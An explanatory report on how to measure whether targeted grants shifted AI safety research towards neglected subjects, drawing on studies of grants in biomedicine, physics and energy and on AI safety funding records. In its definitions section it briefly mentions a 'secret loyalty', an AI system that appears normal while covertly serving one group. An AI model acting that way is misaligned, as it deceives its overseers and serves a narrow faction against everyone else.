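# Measuring whether targeted funding shifted the distribution of AI safety research

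## What it means for funding to shift a research field

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Most of it concerns one system at a time: whether a model behaves reliably, whether it pursues the goals its makers intended, and whether anyone can tell what goes on inside it. Several funders think too few people work on other subjects, so they offer money specifically for those. If papers on a funded subject multiply over the next three years, the increase alone doesn't show that the funding caused it. Researchers might have written some of the papers anyway, and some may be old work under a new name. The rest of the field may also have grown faster, in which case the subject's share of research fell.

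*Targeted funding* is money offered for a subject the funder has chosen, whereas open grants leave the choice to the researcher. The funder usually announces it in a *call*, a published invitation to propose projects, also known as a request for proposals or applications. The *distribution of research* is the share of a field's total effort that goes to each subject, with effort measured in money, papers or people. A *shift* is a change in one subject's share. The absolute amount of work on a subject can rise while its share falls.

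### Three subjects and their blurred edges

*Multi-agent safety* is research on risks that arise when many AI systems, often run by different parties, interact. One question is whether two driving systems that are each competent alone can get in each other's way. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They trained one model on American rules for letting emergency vehicles pass, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and another on Indian conventions, which send them left. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The report excludes from the subject any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system.

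*Structural risk* is risk that arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions and economies, rather than from a single misused or faulty system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. A typical question is whether AI analysis of surveillance data could expose a country's hidden missiles and so pressure even a defensively minded government to escalate early in a crisis.

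*Power concentration* is the use of AI by a small group to gain extreme and unchecked power over everyone else. One worry in *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is a "secret loyalty", in which an AI system appears to behave normally but covertly serves one person or group. One research question in this area is whether an outside auditor could detect such a loyalty.

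These definitions are good enough for conversation, but counting papers requires more precise ones, and structural risk is the hardest to define precisely. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* argues that "structural" is mainly a perspective, which can also be applied to accidents and misuse, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Anyone who wants a category can define one, but its boundaries will be vague. The same problem applies to asking what proportion of *research* is structural. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats structural risks as a category but excludes them from its scope because a single technical solution is unlikely. Someone who equates "the field" with this kind of technical safety will leave much of the structural work out of both the count of structural papers and the total for the field.

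The subjects also overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes power concentration as a systemic risk, one that emerges from collective dynamics and doesn't require any system to behave badly. That is close to the definition of structural risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a structural argument that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent their citizens. 80,000 Hours describes gradual disempowerment as highly overlapping with power concentration, though not identical, since power could pass to AI systems and leave no human holding it. The paper calls for better study of "civilization-scale multi-agent dynamics", so on a generous reading it also belongs to the remaining subject. One can assign each paper to a single subject, so that the shares add up to 100%, or allow several, in which case they can total more.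 Either rule can work if it stays the same from year to year.

### Counts, shares and causes

Suppose a field publishes 400 papers in a year, 40 of them on a neglected subject, and some years later publishes 4,000, with 300 on that subject. The number of papers on the subject has risen seven and a half times, but their share of the field has fallen from 10% to 7.5%. A funder could truthfully report a boom, and a critic could reply, also truthfully, that the field now gives the subject a smaller part of its attention. The share can also rise without any additional papers on the subject. If the field shrinks from 400 papers to 200 and the subject keeps its 40, its share doubles.

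Whether to use the count or the share depends on what the funder wanted. If a problem needs a certain amount of work, the count is probably the better measure, and a falling share in a fast-growing field matters little. If the funder thought the field had its priorities wrong, only the share shows whether those priorities changed.

Showing that a subject grew requires counts from two dates, made in the same way. Showing that its share grew also requires counts of the whole field, defined the same way at both dates, which is difficult for a field that has expanded as quickly as AI safety. Showing that funding caused the growth requires an estimate of the *counterfactual*, which is what researchers would have worked on without the targeted funding. No record contains this, so people have to infer it from other evidence, and several things can mislead them.

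The most obvious alternative explanation for a shift is the *background trend*, the growth or decline that would have happened without the funding. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, a conference abstract, gives this as the reason for comparing topic changes after targeted grants with the baseline rate of change under non-targeted ones. Hammond and colleagues attribute the neglect of multi-agent safety partly to the rarity of systems in which advanced AI agents interact. If they are right, attention to the subject should grow as those systems spread, with or without grants.

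*Selection* can make a researcher's later papers look like a result of a grant even if the grant changed nothing. People who answer a call on power concentration are likely to have been moving towards the subject already, and a sensible funder prefers applicants with some relevant work. A *rejected-applicant comparison* tries to deal with this by comparing the later work of funded applicants with that of similar applicants whom the funder turned down. This removes the difference between people who apply and people who don't, but it cannot detect an effect that the call has on funded and rejected applicants alike. In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) found that rejected applicants to a Swedish foundation moved towards the topics of its calls about as much as funded ones.

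Funding can also lead to *relabelling*, in which researchers describe existing or already planned work in a funder's terms without changing its content. Tuomas Forsberg, writing on a University of Helsinki blog, observes that applicants are often very clever at framing their research to match a thematic call while hoping to pursue their own path once they have the money. Nanotechnology is the familiar case. The blog post *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology* considers whether self-described nanoscientists would go back to being chemists and physicists if the nano funding ended. Its author, an insider, offers an initial guess that nothing would change, and that scientists might simply relabel their work again. *Measuring the development of a common scientific lexicon in nanotechnology* (Arora, Youtie and colleagues, 2013) studied the spread of "nano" terms and found signs of real intellectual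 foundations for the shared vocabulary. The study could not fully separate these from a response to policy, and it is probably impossible to do so with word counts alone.

*Displacement* is the movement of researchers into the funded subject from other safety work rather than from outside the field. The subject's share of the field's papers is nearly the same whether researchers are displaced or newly arrived. Suppose a field has 400 papers, 20 of them on the subject. If newcomers add 20 more, the share becomes 40 of 420, or 9.5%. If existing safety researchers drop other projects to write those 20, it becomes 40 of 400, or 10%. The total number of safety papers grows by 20 only in the first case. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of what the authors worked on before.

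The effect of funding is hard to measure both soon after a call and years later. A funder who publishes a call in spring may choose the winners in autumn, the winners then have to hire, and papers follow a year or two later. A count taken twelve months after the call mostly picks up work that began before it. After five years, much else will have happened to the field, so changes are harder to attribute to the funding.

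Finally, the *measuring instrument* may change. Terms change, databases add sources, and analysts replace keyword lists with language models that read abstracts. Suppose a field publishes 2,000 papers a year for two years, and 100 of them each year concern the subject. A method that finds 60 of the 100 in the first year and 90 in the second will show a rise from 3% to 4.5%, although the true share stayed at 5%. An analyst can correct this by running the newer method over the older papers too.

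### A worked decomposition

Suppose a funder backs one subject, and its share of the field's papers then rises from 5% to 9%. Over the same period, the share of a comparable subject that received no targeted money rises from 5% to 7%. An auditor reads the funded subject's new papers and judges that a quarter of the increase is relabelled work.

| | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
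| Funded subject | 5% | 9% | +4 |
| Unfunded comparison subject | 5% | 7% | +2 |
| Difference between the two changes | | | 2 |
| Relabelled work, according to the audit | | | −1 |
| Remainder | | | 1 |

The first subtraction in the table is a *difference-in-differences*, the change in a funded group minus the change over the same period in a comparison group. Here it is (9 − 5) − (7 − 5) = 2. The comparison subject stands in for the missing counterfactual. It gained 2 points, so our guess is that the funded subject, which started at 5%, would have reached 7% without the money instead of 9%. The two subjects don't need to start at the same level because the calculation uses only the changes.

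*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) describes the central assumption behind this comparison, *parallel trends*, which is that without the funding both subjects would have changed by the same amount on average. There is reason to doubt this, because funders do not choose subjects at random. A funder with good judgement picks a subject that is about to matter. That subject might have climbed to 8% without the funding, in which case the true effect would be half the apparent one. If a funder instead picks subjects because nobody wants to work on them, the comparison may understate the effect.

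Analysts usually check whether the two groups moved together in the years before the treatment. Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often lack the statistical power to detect a divergence, so passing one is weaker evidence than it seems. Failing is also common. Ochiai and Matsuo, in *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, applied the method to 318,061 papers from AI conferences, taking the breakthrough of deep learning in 2012 as the treatment. They estimated a relative increase of 42% in computer-vision publications and 35% in language processing. But when they tested the earlier years, they found parallel trends in hardly any of the research fields they examined, with classical AI as the exception. They also note that their topic labels were assigned automatically and that wrong labels lead to wrong estimates. Their results are therefore much better evidence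 that a large change occurred after 2012 than that deep learning caused it.

Whether parallel trends holds also depends on the scale of measurement, as *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) points out with the example of wages and the logarithm of wages. Suppose the comparison subject had gone from 10% to 14% while the funded subject went from 5% to 9%. Both gained 4 percentage points, so on that scale the estimated effect is zero. But the comparison subject grew by two fifths, and the same proportional growth would have taken the funded subject only to 7%, so on that scale the effect is again 2 points. We can't tell from the data which scale is right. Choosing a comparison subject that starts at the same share, as in the table, avoids the problem.

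The next assumption is *no anticipation*, meaning that the funding has no effect before it arrives. *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) interprets this to mean that nobody could know whether they would receive the treatment. A call for proposals does nearly the opposite, since it is meant to tell people in advance. If rumours of the call had already lifted the funded subject from 4% to 5% by the "before" date, its true starting point was 4%, its counterfactual was 6%, and the effect before the audit was 3 points instead of 2. An analyst who sees an early rise may still not know its cause, because according to *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026), it may reflect anticipation, trends that were never parallel, or both.

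The method also assumes *no spillover*, meaning that funding one subject does not affect the other. Displacement violates this assumption. Suppose the field has 2,000 papers at the later date, so the funded subject has 180 and the comparison subject 140. Suppose also that each would have had 160 without the funding, but the grants led researchers to write 20 papers on the funded subject instead of the comparison subject. The funded subject gained 20 papers, or 1 point, but the calculation gives 2 because it counts both the gain in one subject and the loss in the other. Spillovers can also hide an effect, for instance if the grants pay for software or students that also help the comparison subject. This makes it hard to choose a comparison, because a neighbouring subject is the most likely both to share the background trend and to lose researchers to the funded subject.

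The audit subtraction assumes that the auditor can recognise relabelled work, that the authors would have produced it anyway, and that the comparison subject contains none. If 1 point of the comparison subject's rise was also relabelling, its real growth was 1 point and the funded subject's was 3, so the difference is 2. Subtracting another point would count the same correction twice. An auditor should therefore read papers from both subjects, preferably without knowing which one was funded.

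Relabelling is hard to recognise. Continuity with an author's earlier papers is evidence of relabelling but not proof, because researchers may partly adapt a project to suit a funder. Classifying each paper as simply relabelled or not would miss these partial changes. In *The art of getting funded*, Laudel (2006) interviewed experimental physicists in Australia and Germany and found that they had strategies for selecting funding sources and for adapting their research to them. These strategies differed between the two countries and between top scientists and others.

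If every assumption holds, the 9% consists of 5 percentage points that were there at the start, 2 from the background trend, 1 from relabelling and 1 that the funding caused. That last point is 20 papers in a field of 2,000 but only 4 in a field of 400, where a few misclassified abstracts could erase it. A share can also move by a point in a year with no identifiable cause, and there is no good way to put a margin of error on the funding's effect. The standard statistical methods, as Roth and colleagues explain, rely on having many treated and many untreated groups, and here there is one of each.

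### What there is to count

For AI safety, the available evidence comes from grants, papers and workshops, headcounts, and agenda maps. Grant records show how much money was promised for each purpose stated at the time of the award. They appear early, but they record plans, which can change. Josie Coburn's *Why researchers change direction* draws on interviews with 21 biomedical scientists to examine what prompts such changes. Grant records also omit private gifts and what AI companies spend on their own staff.

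Counts of papers and workshops measure finished work and organised meetings, which come later than grants. A simple count gives a short note the same weight as a two-year project. The result also depends on which papers are included. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a study of Norwegian and Swiss grants, found that papers acknowledging targeted funding had a more distinctive focus, while the same researchers' wider output shifted less.

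Headcounts measure either people or full-time equivalents (FTE), which count two half-time people as one. The two figures can differ widely in a small subject. For example, 80,000 Hours knew of "a few dozen people" working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer doing so full time.

Agenda maps are surveys that list the field's lines of research and who pursues them. They count distinct programmes of work, so an agenda may get a single entry whether it has one part-time researcher or fifty employees.

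## What targeted grants did in other sciences

Researchers have measured the effects of targeted grants in biomedicine, engineering, physics and energy, where long publication records show what people worked on before they got the money. The five most relevant studies suggest that a grant seldom changes what an established researcher works on very much, and their findings differ on whether the money causes the changes that do occur.

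### Measuring how close a researcher is to a subject

The usual measure is *topic similarity*, a score, computed from texts, of how close a researcher's papers are to the subject of a call. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used it to estimate how far biomedical scientists will change direction in exchange for money. His score depends on the topics that two documents share. The formula, from Myers's online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, is

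Sim(*a*, *b*) = the sum over all topics *j* of *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*), where *w*(*j*, *x*) = λ(*j*, *x*) × √(1/*f*(*j*)).

Here *f* is how often a topic occurs in the whole literature, and λ rises with the number of times the topic appears in document *x*. Rare topics count for more. If one topic is nine times rarer than another and everything else is equal, its weight is three times as high in each document, so it adds nine times as much to the score.

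The score has no natural unit, so Myers illustrates it with a published trial of a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. If the same scientist then moved as far as the average NIH applicant does, the next project would be something like a DNA vaccine against the monkey counterpart of HIV. A trial of a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys would be one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) closer to the original work, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses would be one standard deviation further away. All three would probably look like the same line of research to an outsider.

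A study of British grants used a related score that compares researchers with their own past. Emil Madsen and Mathias Nielsen published it in 2024, and Madsen (2021), in *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?*, a doctoral thesis, gives a full earlier version, from which the figures below come. They assigned each paper to one of 868 topics, using a map that groups some 20 million publications by their citations. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of a researcher's papers on each topic in two periods, the similarity of the periods is

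*S*(*P*, *Q*) = Σ *P*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ / (√Σ*P*ᵢ² × √Σ*Q*ᵢ²),

which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an identical mix. Someone who divides their papers equally between topics A and B before a grant, and equally between A and C during it, scores 0.5. Someone who goes from A alone to 80% A and 20% B still scores 0.97, so the measure barely registers a sideline.

A low score on this measure shows that a researcher moved, but not whether they moved towards the funder's subject. Scoring papers by their similarity to the text of a funding call shows the direction, but that score also rises when researchers merely adopt the call's vocabulary. Citations are probably less affected by such relabelling, because researchers who rename an old project are likely to keep citing the same papers.

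### The price of a change of direction

Myers's data come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research. Scientists commonly propose their own projects to the NIH, but the agency also issues calls that set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. NIH staff told Myers that they develop calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency has no active grants, which is much like the motive of the AI safety funders. Requests from Congress also influence the calls.

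Myers studied who applied and who didn't for more than 400 of these calls. In his model, a scientist's decision to apply depends on how similar the call is to their earlier work, how much money it offers, and how many competitors they expect. Generous calls attract more applicants, which discourages some scientists from applying, so an analyst who ignores competition will underestimate how much scientists care about money.

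These choices imply how much more funding scientists would need to take on a more distant project. According to the published appendix, a scientist is indifferent between a project one standard deviation closer than average and an average project with four times the expected grant funding. The Zika researcher would need a fourfold increase to prefer the DNA vaccine to the dengue trial. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2023), give an elasticity of about 0.1, meaning that 10% more expected funding changes similarity by about 1%. Expected funding is the size of an award multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder can raise it by accepting more applicants or offering larger grants.

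People often quote the 2018 working paper, which differs somewhat from the published version. According to the working paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, changing a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation would take four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract gives neither figure and says only that a small change requires "a substantial amount of funding in expectation", though the multiple of four still appears in the appendix. Myers also came to view targeted grants more favourably. In 2018 he thought the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were quite similar, but by 2020 he thought the higher productivity of the scientists who pursue targeted grants might more than offset the extra cost.

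Another estimate comes from Myers, who wrote in a 2019 blog post, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, that it would take roughly $4 million to get a scientist to change their research by 30%. That is much more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. Yet changes of that size are common in the data, so scientists evidently make them for reasons other than targeted funding calls. All these prices are inferred from which grants scientists applied for. None comes from an experiment that offered much larger grants to randomly chosen scientists.

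A funder can also avoid paying researchers to change direction by giving the money to people who already do similar work, and they make up most of the applicants. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of Myers's paper, compares scientists by how similar their work is to a call. Being in the top percentile raises the chance of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile does. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), an analysis of biomedical publications, found signs that work outside a team's familiar area has less impact, and endorses the view that the best way to promote a topic is to fund those already working on it. A funder who follows this advice may get many more papers on the topic without any researcher changing direction, and a study of topic changes would miss that effect.

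### How long the change lasts

Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning a grant differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the objectives of the call. According to his 2019 post, both differences faded after four to five years. But in his 2023 slides, he answers "yes" to whether the redirections persist. Both statements can be true if "persist" means lasting for some years rather than permanently, but they would give a funder quite different expectations. Madsen and Nielsen, and later Mancuso and Broström, cite the published paper as evidence of a temporary shift.

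Madsen and Nielsen's data cover 10,475 grants from two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences and one for biology. Of these, 900 were targeted. The other 9,575 were open grants, and their holders form the comparison group. The table gives the average similarity between each researcher's papers from different periods.

| Papers compared | Targeted grants | Open grants |
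|---|---|---|
| Before the grant and from the grant | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Before the grant and after it | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| From the grant and after it | 0.60 | 0.65 |

During the grant, researchers with targeted grants moved further from their earlier topics than the other group did, by 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1. Afterwards, the gap was 0.01. Madsen and Nielsen then matched the groups on seven characteristics, including citations, career stage, discipline and grant size, which left 5,184 grants. In the matched sample, the gap was 0.084 during the grant and 0.021 afterwards. With a second statistical model, better suited to scores that cluster at 0 and 1, the gaps were 0.055 and 0.015, and the later one was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

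Madsen and Nielsen counted only papers that came out of the grant as "during" papers, and treated everything else the researcher wrote as unrelated to it. One grant is usually narrower than a whole career, which is presumably why the holders of open grants also seem to leave their subject and return. Some of the researchers in the table who appear to leave for a funded subject and come back may never have left their own. They may have run a side project for the funder that then ended.

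In a 2026 study of Norwegian and Swiss programmes, the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) compared the wider publications of lead researchers before, during and after targeted grants with those of researchers on open grants. Topics changed gradually and by similar amounts in both groups. There was no clear evidence of larger or more abrupt shifts under targeted funding, even though the papers from the targeted grants themselves stood out.

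The RoRI team used a map of citations to assign each publication to a topic, then measured how a researcher's tendency to publish on each topic changed after the award. When the team presented the design in 2025, the data also included a Danish foundation and covered more than 10,000 targeted grants from 100 programmes (*Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*). Initial results suggested "a close alignment" between researchers' publications and the targeted funding. The funding may still have caused little extra shift, because grants to people already working on a subject will closely match their publications from the start.

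In its news report *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape …*, Science|Business took the result to mean that targeted calls don't shift what scientists study in the longer term. RoRI interprets it more cautiously, noting that programmes labelled "targeted" differ greatly in aims and design, and that an average over a hundred of them could easily hide a few that worked. RoRI also measured only publications, so it would have missed effects on patents or on work with outside organisations.

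### Calls that brought in new people

A study of energy research provides evidence that the design of a funding call matters. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared the publications of scientists funded by the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation with those of matched controls. The Sloan Foundation, which funded the study, wanted to know whether a new priority draws established scientists away from other subjects or brings in new people. After the award, the funded scientists' papers became more similar to the topic of the grant than the controls' papers did.

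The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that explicitly tries to attract scientists who are new to clean energy. It was smaller for general calls, such as those from the National Science Foundation's traditional directorates. Popp and colleagues conclude that efforts to bring new researchers to a topic can succeed, which is the most encouraging result for funders in the five studies.

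However, ARPA-E's larger effect may come from whom it chose rather than from anything its grants did to them. An agency that looks for outsiders will fund people whose earlier work is far from the subject, and they have more room to move toward it than someone who already works on it. Myers and Tham (2023) similarly found that the design of research grants in general matters more for who pursues the money than for the strategies of those who receive it. For a funder who wants outsiders, choosing them may be enough. But the controls in the energy study were not rejected applicants, and the ARPA-E winners had all decided to propose a clean-energy project. Some of them might have pursued it without the grant.

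*Off the beaten path*, a study of academics who enter new fields, found no relation between grants and whether academics entered a new field. Among those who did, it found tentative signs that grant holders moved further from their earlier work. Perhaps grants do less to prompt a move into a new field than to help researchers make a bigger one.

### Whether the call or the money moves people

Comparing funded applicants with rejected ones is the obvious way to isolate the effect of the money. For their working paper *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) obtained records from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research of everyone who applied to 21 calls from 2011 to 2018. For each call, they also found comparable scientists in the same fields who had not applied. They scored everyone's publications against the text of the call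 and compared the changes using difference-in-differences.

They expected applicants to move towards the call more than non-applicants, and winners to move more than rejected applicants. Applicants did move more than non-applicants, but winners' research moved towards the call at a rate that was not statistically different from that of rejected applicants. Differences in how much the two groups published afterwards could not explain this. The lack of a shift was most striking among winners who were men or junior researchers. The money may still have had a small effect, but the finding counts against the assumption that grants steer research by paying for it.

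One interpretation is that the call for proposals itself changes what researchers work on. Mancuso and Broström distinguish a *funding effect*, which comes from the grant's resources and obligations, from an *application effect*, which reaches everyone who applies. Writing a proposal takes weeks of reading and talking to possible partners, and applicants may keep the ideas and collaborators they gain even if they are rejected. Some then find money elsewhere, or carry out a smaller version of the project without it. Mancuso and Broström cite an earlier study of 775 applicants to a Swiss programme for interdisciplinary research, in which applicants, whether or not they won, later published more than comparable researchers who had not applied.

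The other explanation is selection, meaning that applicants were already interested in the topic before the call. A scientist who became interested last year might apply this year, be rejected, and work on the topic anyway. Winners and losers would then shift toward the topic by similar amounts, and by more than non-applicants, as in the Swedish data, even if the call had changed nobody's interests. Matching can make non-applicants resemble applicants in their past publications, but it can't easily capture an interest that has not yet led to a paper. Mancuso and Broström write in the published version that they do not claim to have definitively separated the two explanations.

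*How project funding contributes to science society communication*, published in Forskningspolitikk, describes thematic calls as a message from society to science that lets researchers already interested in a problem adjust their work to it. If this is right, calls depend on existing interest but still change the research that comes from it.

If a call for proposals leads researchers to change topic whether or not they win a grant, rejected applicants are part of the benefit, and a count of funded projects understates what the programme achieved. The funder might then shift more researchers by advertising widely than by making each grant larger, although a call with little money would presumably soon stop attracting proposals. If applicants were already moving to the topic, the growth would have happened without the call, and the money at most helped some of them do more.

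Several kinds of evidence could tell the readings apart:

- **The years before the call.** If applicants were already approaching the subject at the same rate, selection is the likelier explanation. A turn after publication of the call points to the call. A jump in the first few months does not, because those papers must have been under way already.
- **Chance differences in who hears about it.** A funder could draw up a list of suitable researchers, send a personal invitation to a random half, and later compare everyone on the list, including those who never applied. Any difference would come from the invitation. If the call is also public, many of the others will see it too, and the experiment will understate the effect.
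- **Subjects that narrowly missed selection.** Funders often consider more subjects than they choose. If similar researchers moved just as much towards a subject that never got its call, the call probably did little.
- **What rejected applicants did next.** Their later papers may follow the specific plan in their proposal or merely drift in the general direction of the field. A close match with a plan that was new to them would suggest that writing the proposal mattered.

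This last kind of evidence should include the applicants' other grants, because the Swedish result could also arise if most rejected applicants found money elsewhere for the same project. Both groups would then have had funding, and comparing them would reveal little about its effect. The NIH lets scientists revise a failed application to a targeted call and resubmit it as an open one, and Myers notes in his appendix that the agency's data do not link the two. Some of the "losers" in his comparison may therefore have done the proposed work with an open grant, in which case he underestimated the effect of the funding.

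That makes it harder to explain why Myers found a difference between winners and losers while Mancuso and Broström did not. One possible reason is cost, since laboratory biology is expensive and a rejected applicant may be unable to afford any version of the project. Another is that the Swedish calls were broad enough for applicants to address them through their ordinary work. Neither study can show whether either explanation is right.

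The studies also measure different things, because they use different comparison groups.

| Groups compared | What the difference between them contains |
|---|---|
| Funded and rejected applicants to one call | The effect of the money, but not of the call |
| Applicants and similar non-applicants | The effect of applying, any effect of the money on winners, and movement already under way |
| Holders of targeted and open grants | The effect of the funder choosing the subject, and differences in who applies |
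| Funded researchers and similar researchers without that grant | The effects of the call and the money, and movement already under way |

So the energy study, which found a clear shift, and the Swedish study, which found no difference between winners and losers, can both be right. Popp and colleagues measured the combined result of everything in the bottom row. If Mancuso and Broström had compared only their winners with non-applicants, they might well have reported that targeted funding worked.

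### How far this carries over to AI safety

All five studies concern fields with established researchers, most of whom already had a research subject before the grant. Madsen and Nielsen's sample included only researchers with at least two papers from before the grant, two from the grant and two from afterwards. Many people in AI safety would not qualify because they are new to research or to the field.

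Newcomers can change the distribution of research even if nobody switches subjects. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 work on a neglected subject, and 500 newcomers arrive over two years. If 50 of the newcomers choose the subject, its share rises from 5% to 6.7%. Without newcomers, 17 existing researchers would have to switch to it to produce the same share. A study that follows only people with a publication record would not detect the shift caused by newcomers.

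Redirection may be expensive because researchers are reluctant to leave the subject they know. If so, an interpretability specialist would be expensive to move to power concentration, but someone whose first serious project is on power concentration should be just as reluctant to leave it, and would tend to return to it after working on something else. This is a reason to think that targeted money goes further on doctoral students and career changers than on established staff, though none of the five studies tests this directly.

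In *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, Dugoua (2025) examines whether government funding produces new scientists by counting doctoral dissertations on energy technology from 1980 to 2020. Dugoua notes that economic models of energy often assume a fixed supply of researchers, whom subsidies can only move between clean and dirty technologies. An analyst of AI safety could similarly count dissertations, or each author's first safety paper, by subject.

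The price of getting researchers to change topics probably doesn't carry over from biomedicine to AI safety. Single pieces of equipment in a biomedical laboratory routinely cost more than $100,000, according to Myers's appendix, and specialised knowledge is a further obstacle. Someone who moves from testing one language model to testing several that interact can keep the same computers and much of the same code. But a machine-learning engineer who moves to structural risk would have to learn a good deal of economics or political science. Modest grants might therefore draw researchers into multi-agent safety but attract hardly any to structural risk. For structural risk, a funder may do better to recruit social scientists, an approach similar to ARPA-E's.

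Private funding complicates the comparison in other ways. The British councils and the RoRI programmes had open grants as well as targeted ones, and the open grants served as a baseline. A foundation that offers only targeted grants has no such baseline, and only the foundation knows whom it rejected. Rejected applicants may also be in a weaker position than those in Sweden. A professor can often pursue an unfunded idea on a small scale, but an independent researcher who lives from grant to grant may have to take another job. If many do, funding matters more in AI safety than the Swedish result suggests. A study of later papers' topics would also miss this effect, because people who leave research stop publishing.

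Much AI safety research happens inside companies, where grants have little direct reach. Myers notes that most scientists at public and non-profit institutions choose their own pursuits with minimal oversight. Company employees usually have managers who set priorities. If half of a field's research takes place in companies and targeted grants raise a subject's share by 4 percentage points in the other half, its share of the whole field rises by only 2 points. Companies also hire grant holders, and one who leaves a funded project for a company and changes subject there would look in the data like someone who reverted when the grant ended.

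In a small field, it is also hard to find researchers a call has not influenced. Most multi-agent researchers will probably hear about a large call on multi-agent safety, and some will change their plans without applying. If a call alone can influence people, these non-applicants are a poor comparison group, and comparing applicants with them will underestimate the effect of applying.

The standard measures of topic also need adapting. A map that divides all of science into 868 topics may put most AI safety papers into one or two of them, so a move from interpretability to multi-agent safety would not show up. Madsen and Nielsen repeated their main analysis with 3,972 topics, but even that may be too coarse. Scores based on wording can make finer distinctions, but in a field whose vocabulary changes every year, papers may come to resemble a funding call because everyone has adopted its terms.

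The gap between targeted and open grants in the matched British sample was about a quarter of a standard deviation. By the usual formula, a study needs about 270 people in each group to detect a difference of that size four times out of five. A study of a call with 30 winners could reliably detect only an effect about twice as large, even with an unlimited supply of rejected applicants for comparison. Most single calls in AI safety are therefore too small to reveal an effect the size of the British one, and a funder could learn very little from a finding of "no significant difference" in one of them.

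## What grant records show about AI safety funding

Even a funding call too small for the statistical comparisons used in other sciences leaves a record of who got how much and for what. In AI safety, these records are scattered across the websites of dozens of funders. One public dataset covering the field's history from 2005 to June 2026 collects some of these records and sorts them by research direction, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do). It has 79 entries for grants, worth a total of $763.6 million.

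### Four kinds of money

The dataset's compiler kept four kinds of funding separate because adding them would count some money twice and include some that was never paid.

| Kind of money | Amount | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised grants | $763.6 million | $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy to Redwood Research in 2021 |
| Yearly donor totals | $304.5 million for Open Philanthropy | $81.7 million for technical safety in 2021 |
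| Equity | $268.5 million | $50 million for Goodfire, an interpretability company |
| Pledges, budgets and estimates | Not added up | About $160 million pledged by the FTX Future Fund |

Open Philanthropy, the field's largest private funder, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its funding appears as $176.8 million in itemised grants and $304.5 million in yearly totals. Adding the two would presumably count most of the itemised grants twice. Equity is listed separately because investors expect a return, and pledges are because they can fail. The FTX Future Fund's pledges failed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. By then the fund had paid only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants.

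In practice the categories are less distinct. The dataset includes $144 million in "itemised" grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but that amount is the sum of SFF's yearly totals from 2020 to 2025. SFF recommended 88 grants in 2025 alone, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by the funding platform Manifund, so some of the dataset's 79 entries stand for dozens of grants each. Not all of the $144 million was for AI safety. In 2025, about $29 million of SFF's $34 million went to AI, and most of the rest went to biosecurity and other causes.

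Trends in funding depend on how multi-year grants are assigned to years. The dataset's compiler reports that governance funding rose 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, but gives no figure for 2019. In 2019, Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University. Counting the whole grant in 2019 would mean that governance funding fell by about two thirds between 2019 and 2023, while spreading it evenly over the five years would add $11 million to each.

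### The arrival of governments

Until 2023 nearly all the recorded money came from philanthropists. Then the British government set up a £100 million taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute, and other countries followed. The dataset contains $339 million from governments. The largest amounts are $159 million from the British institute, $74 million from ARIA (a British research agency), $36.5 million from Canada's safety institute, $20 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $19.7 million from Australia's institute. The compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

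Philanthropy is still ahead over the whole period, with $415 million, but governments account for about 59% of the $577 million recorded from 2022 onwards. Much of the government total consists of programme budgets rather than money paid out. Canada's entry is 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, and Australia's covers four years. These budgets may pay for civil servants, offices and computers as well as research grants, and a later government can cut them. Without the four entries that the compiler identifies as stated budgets (the British taskforce, ARIA, Canada and Australia), the government total falls to $84 million and its share since 2022 falls to 26%.

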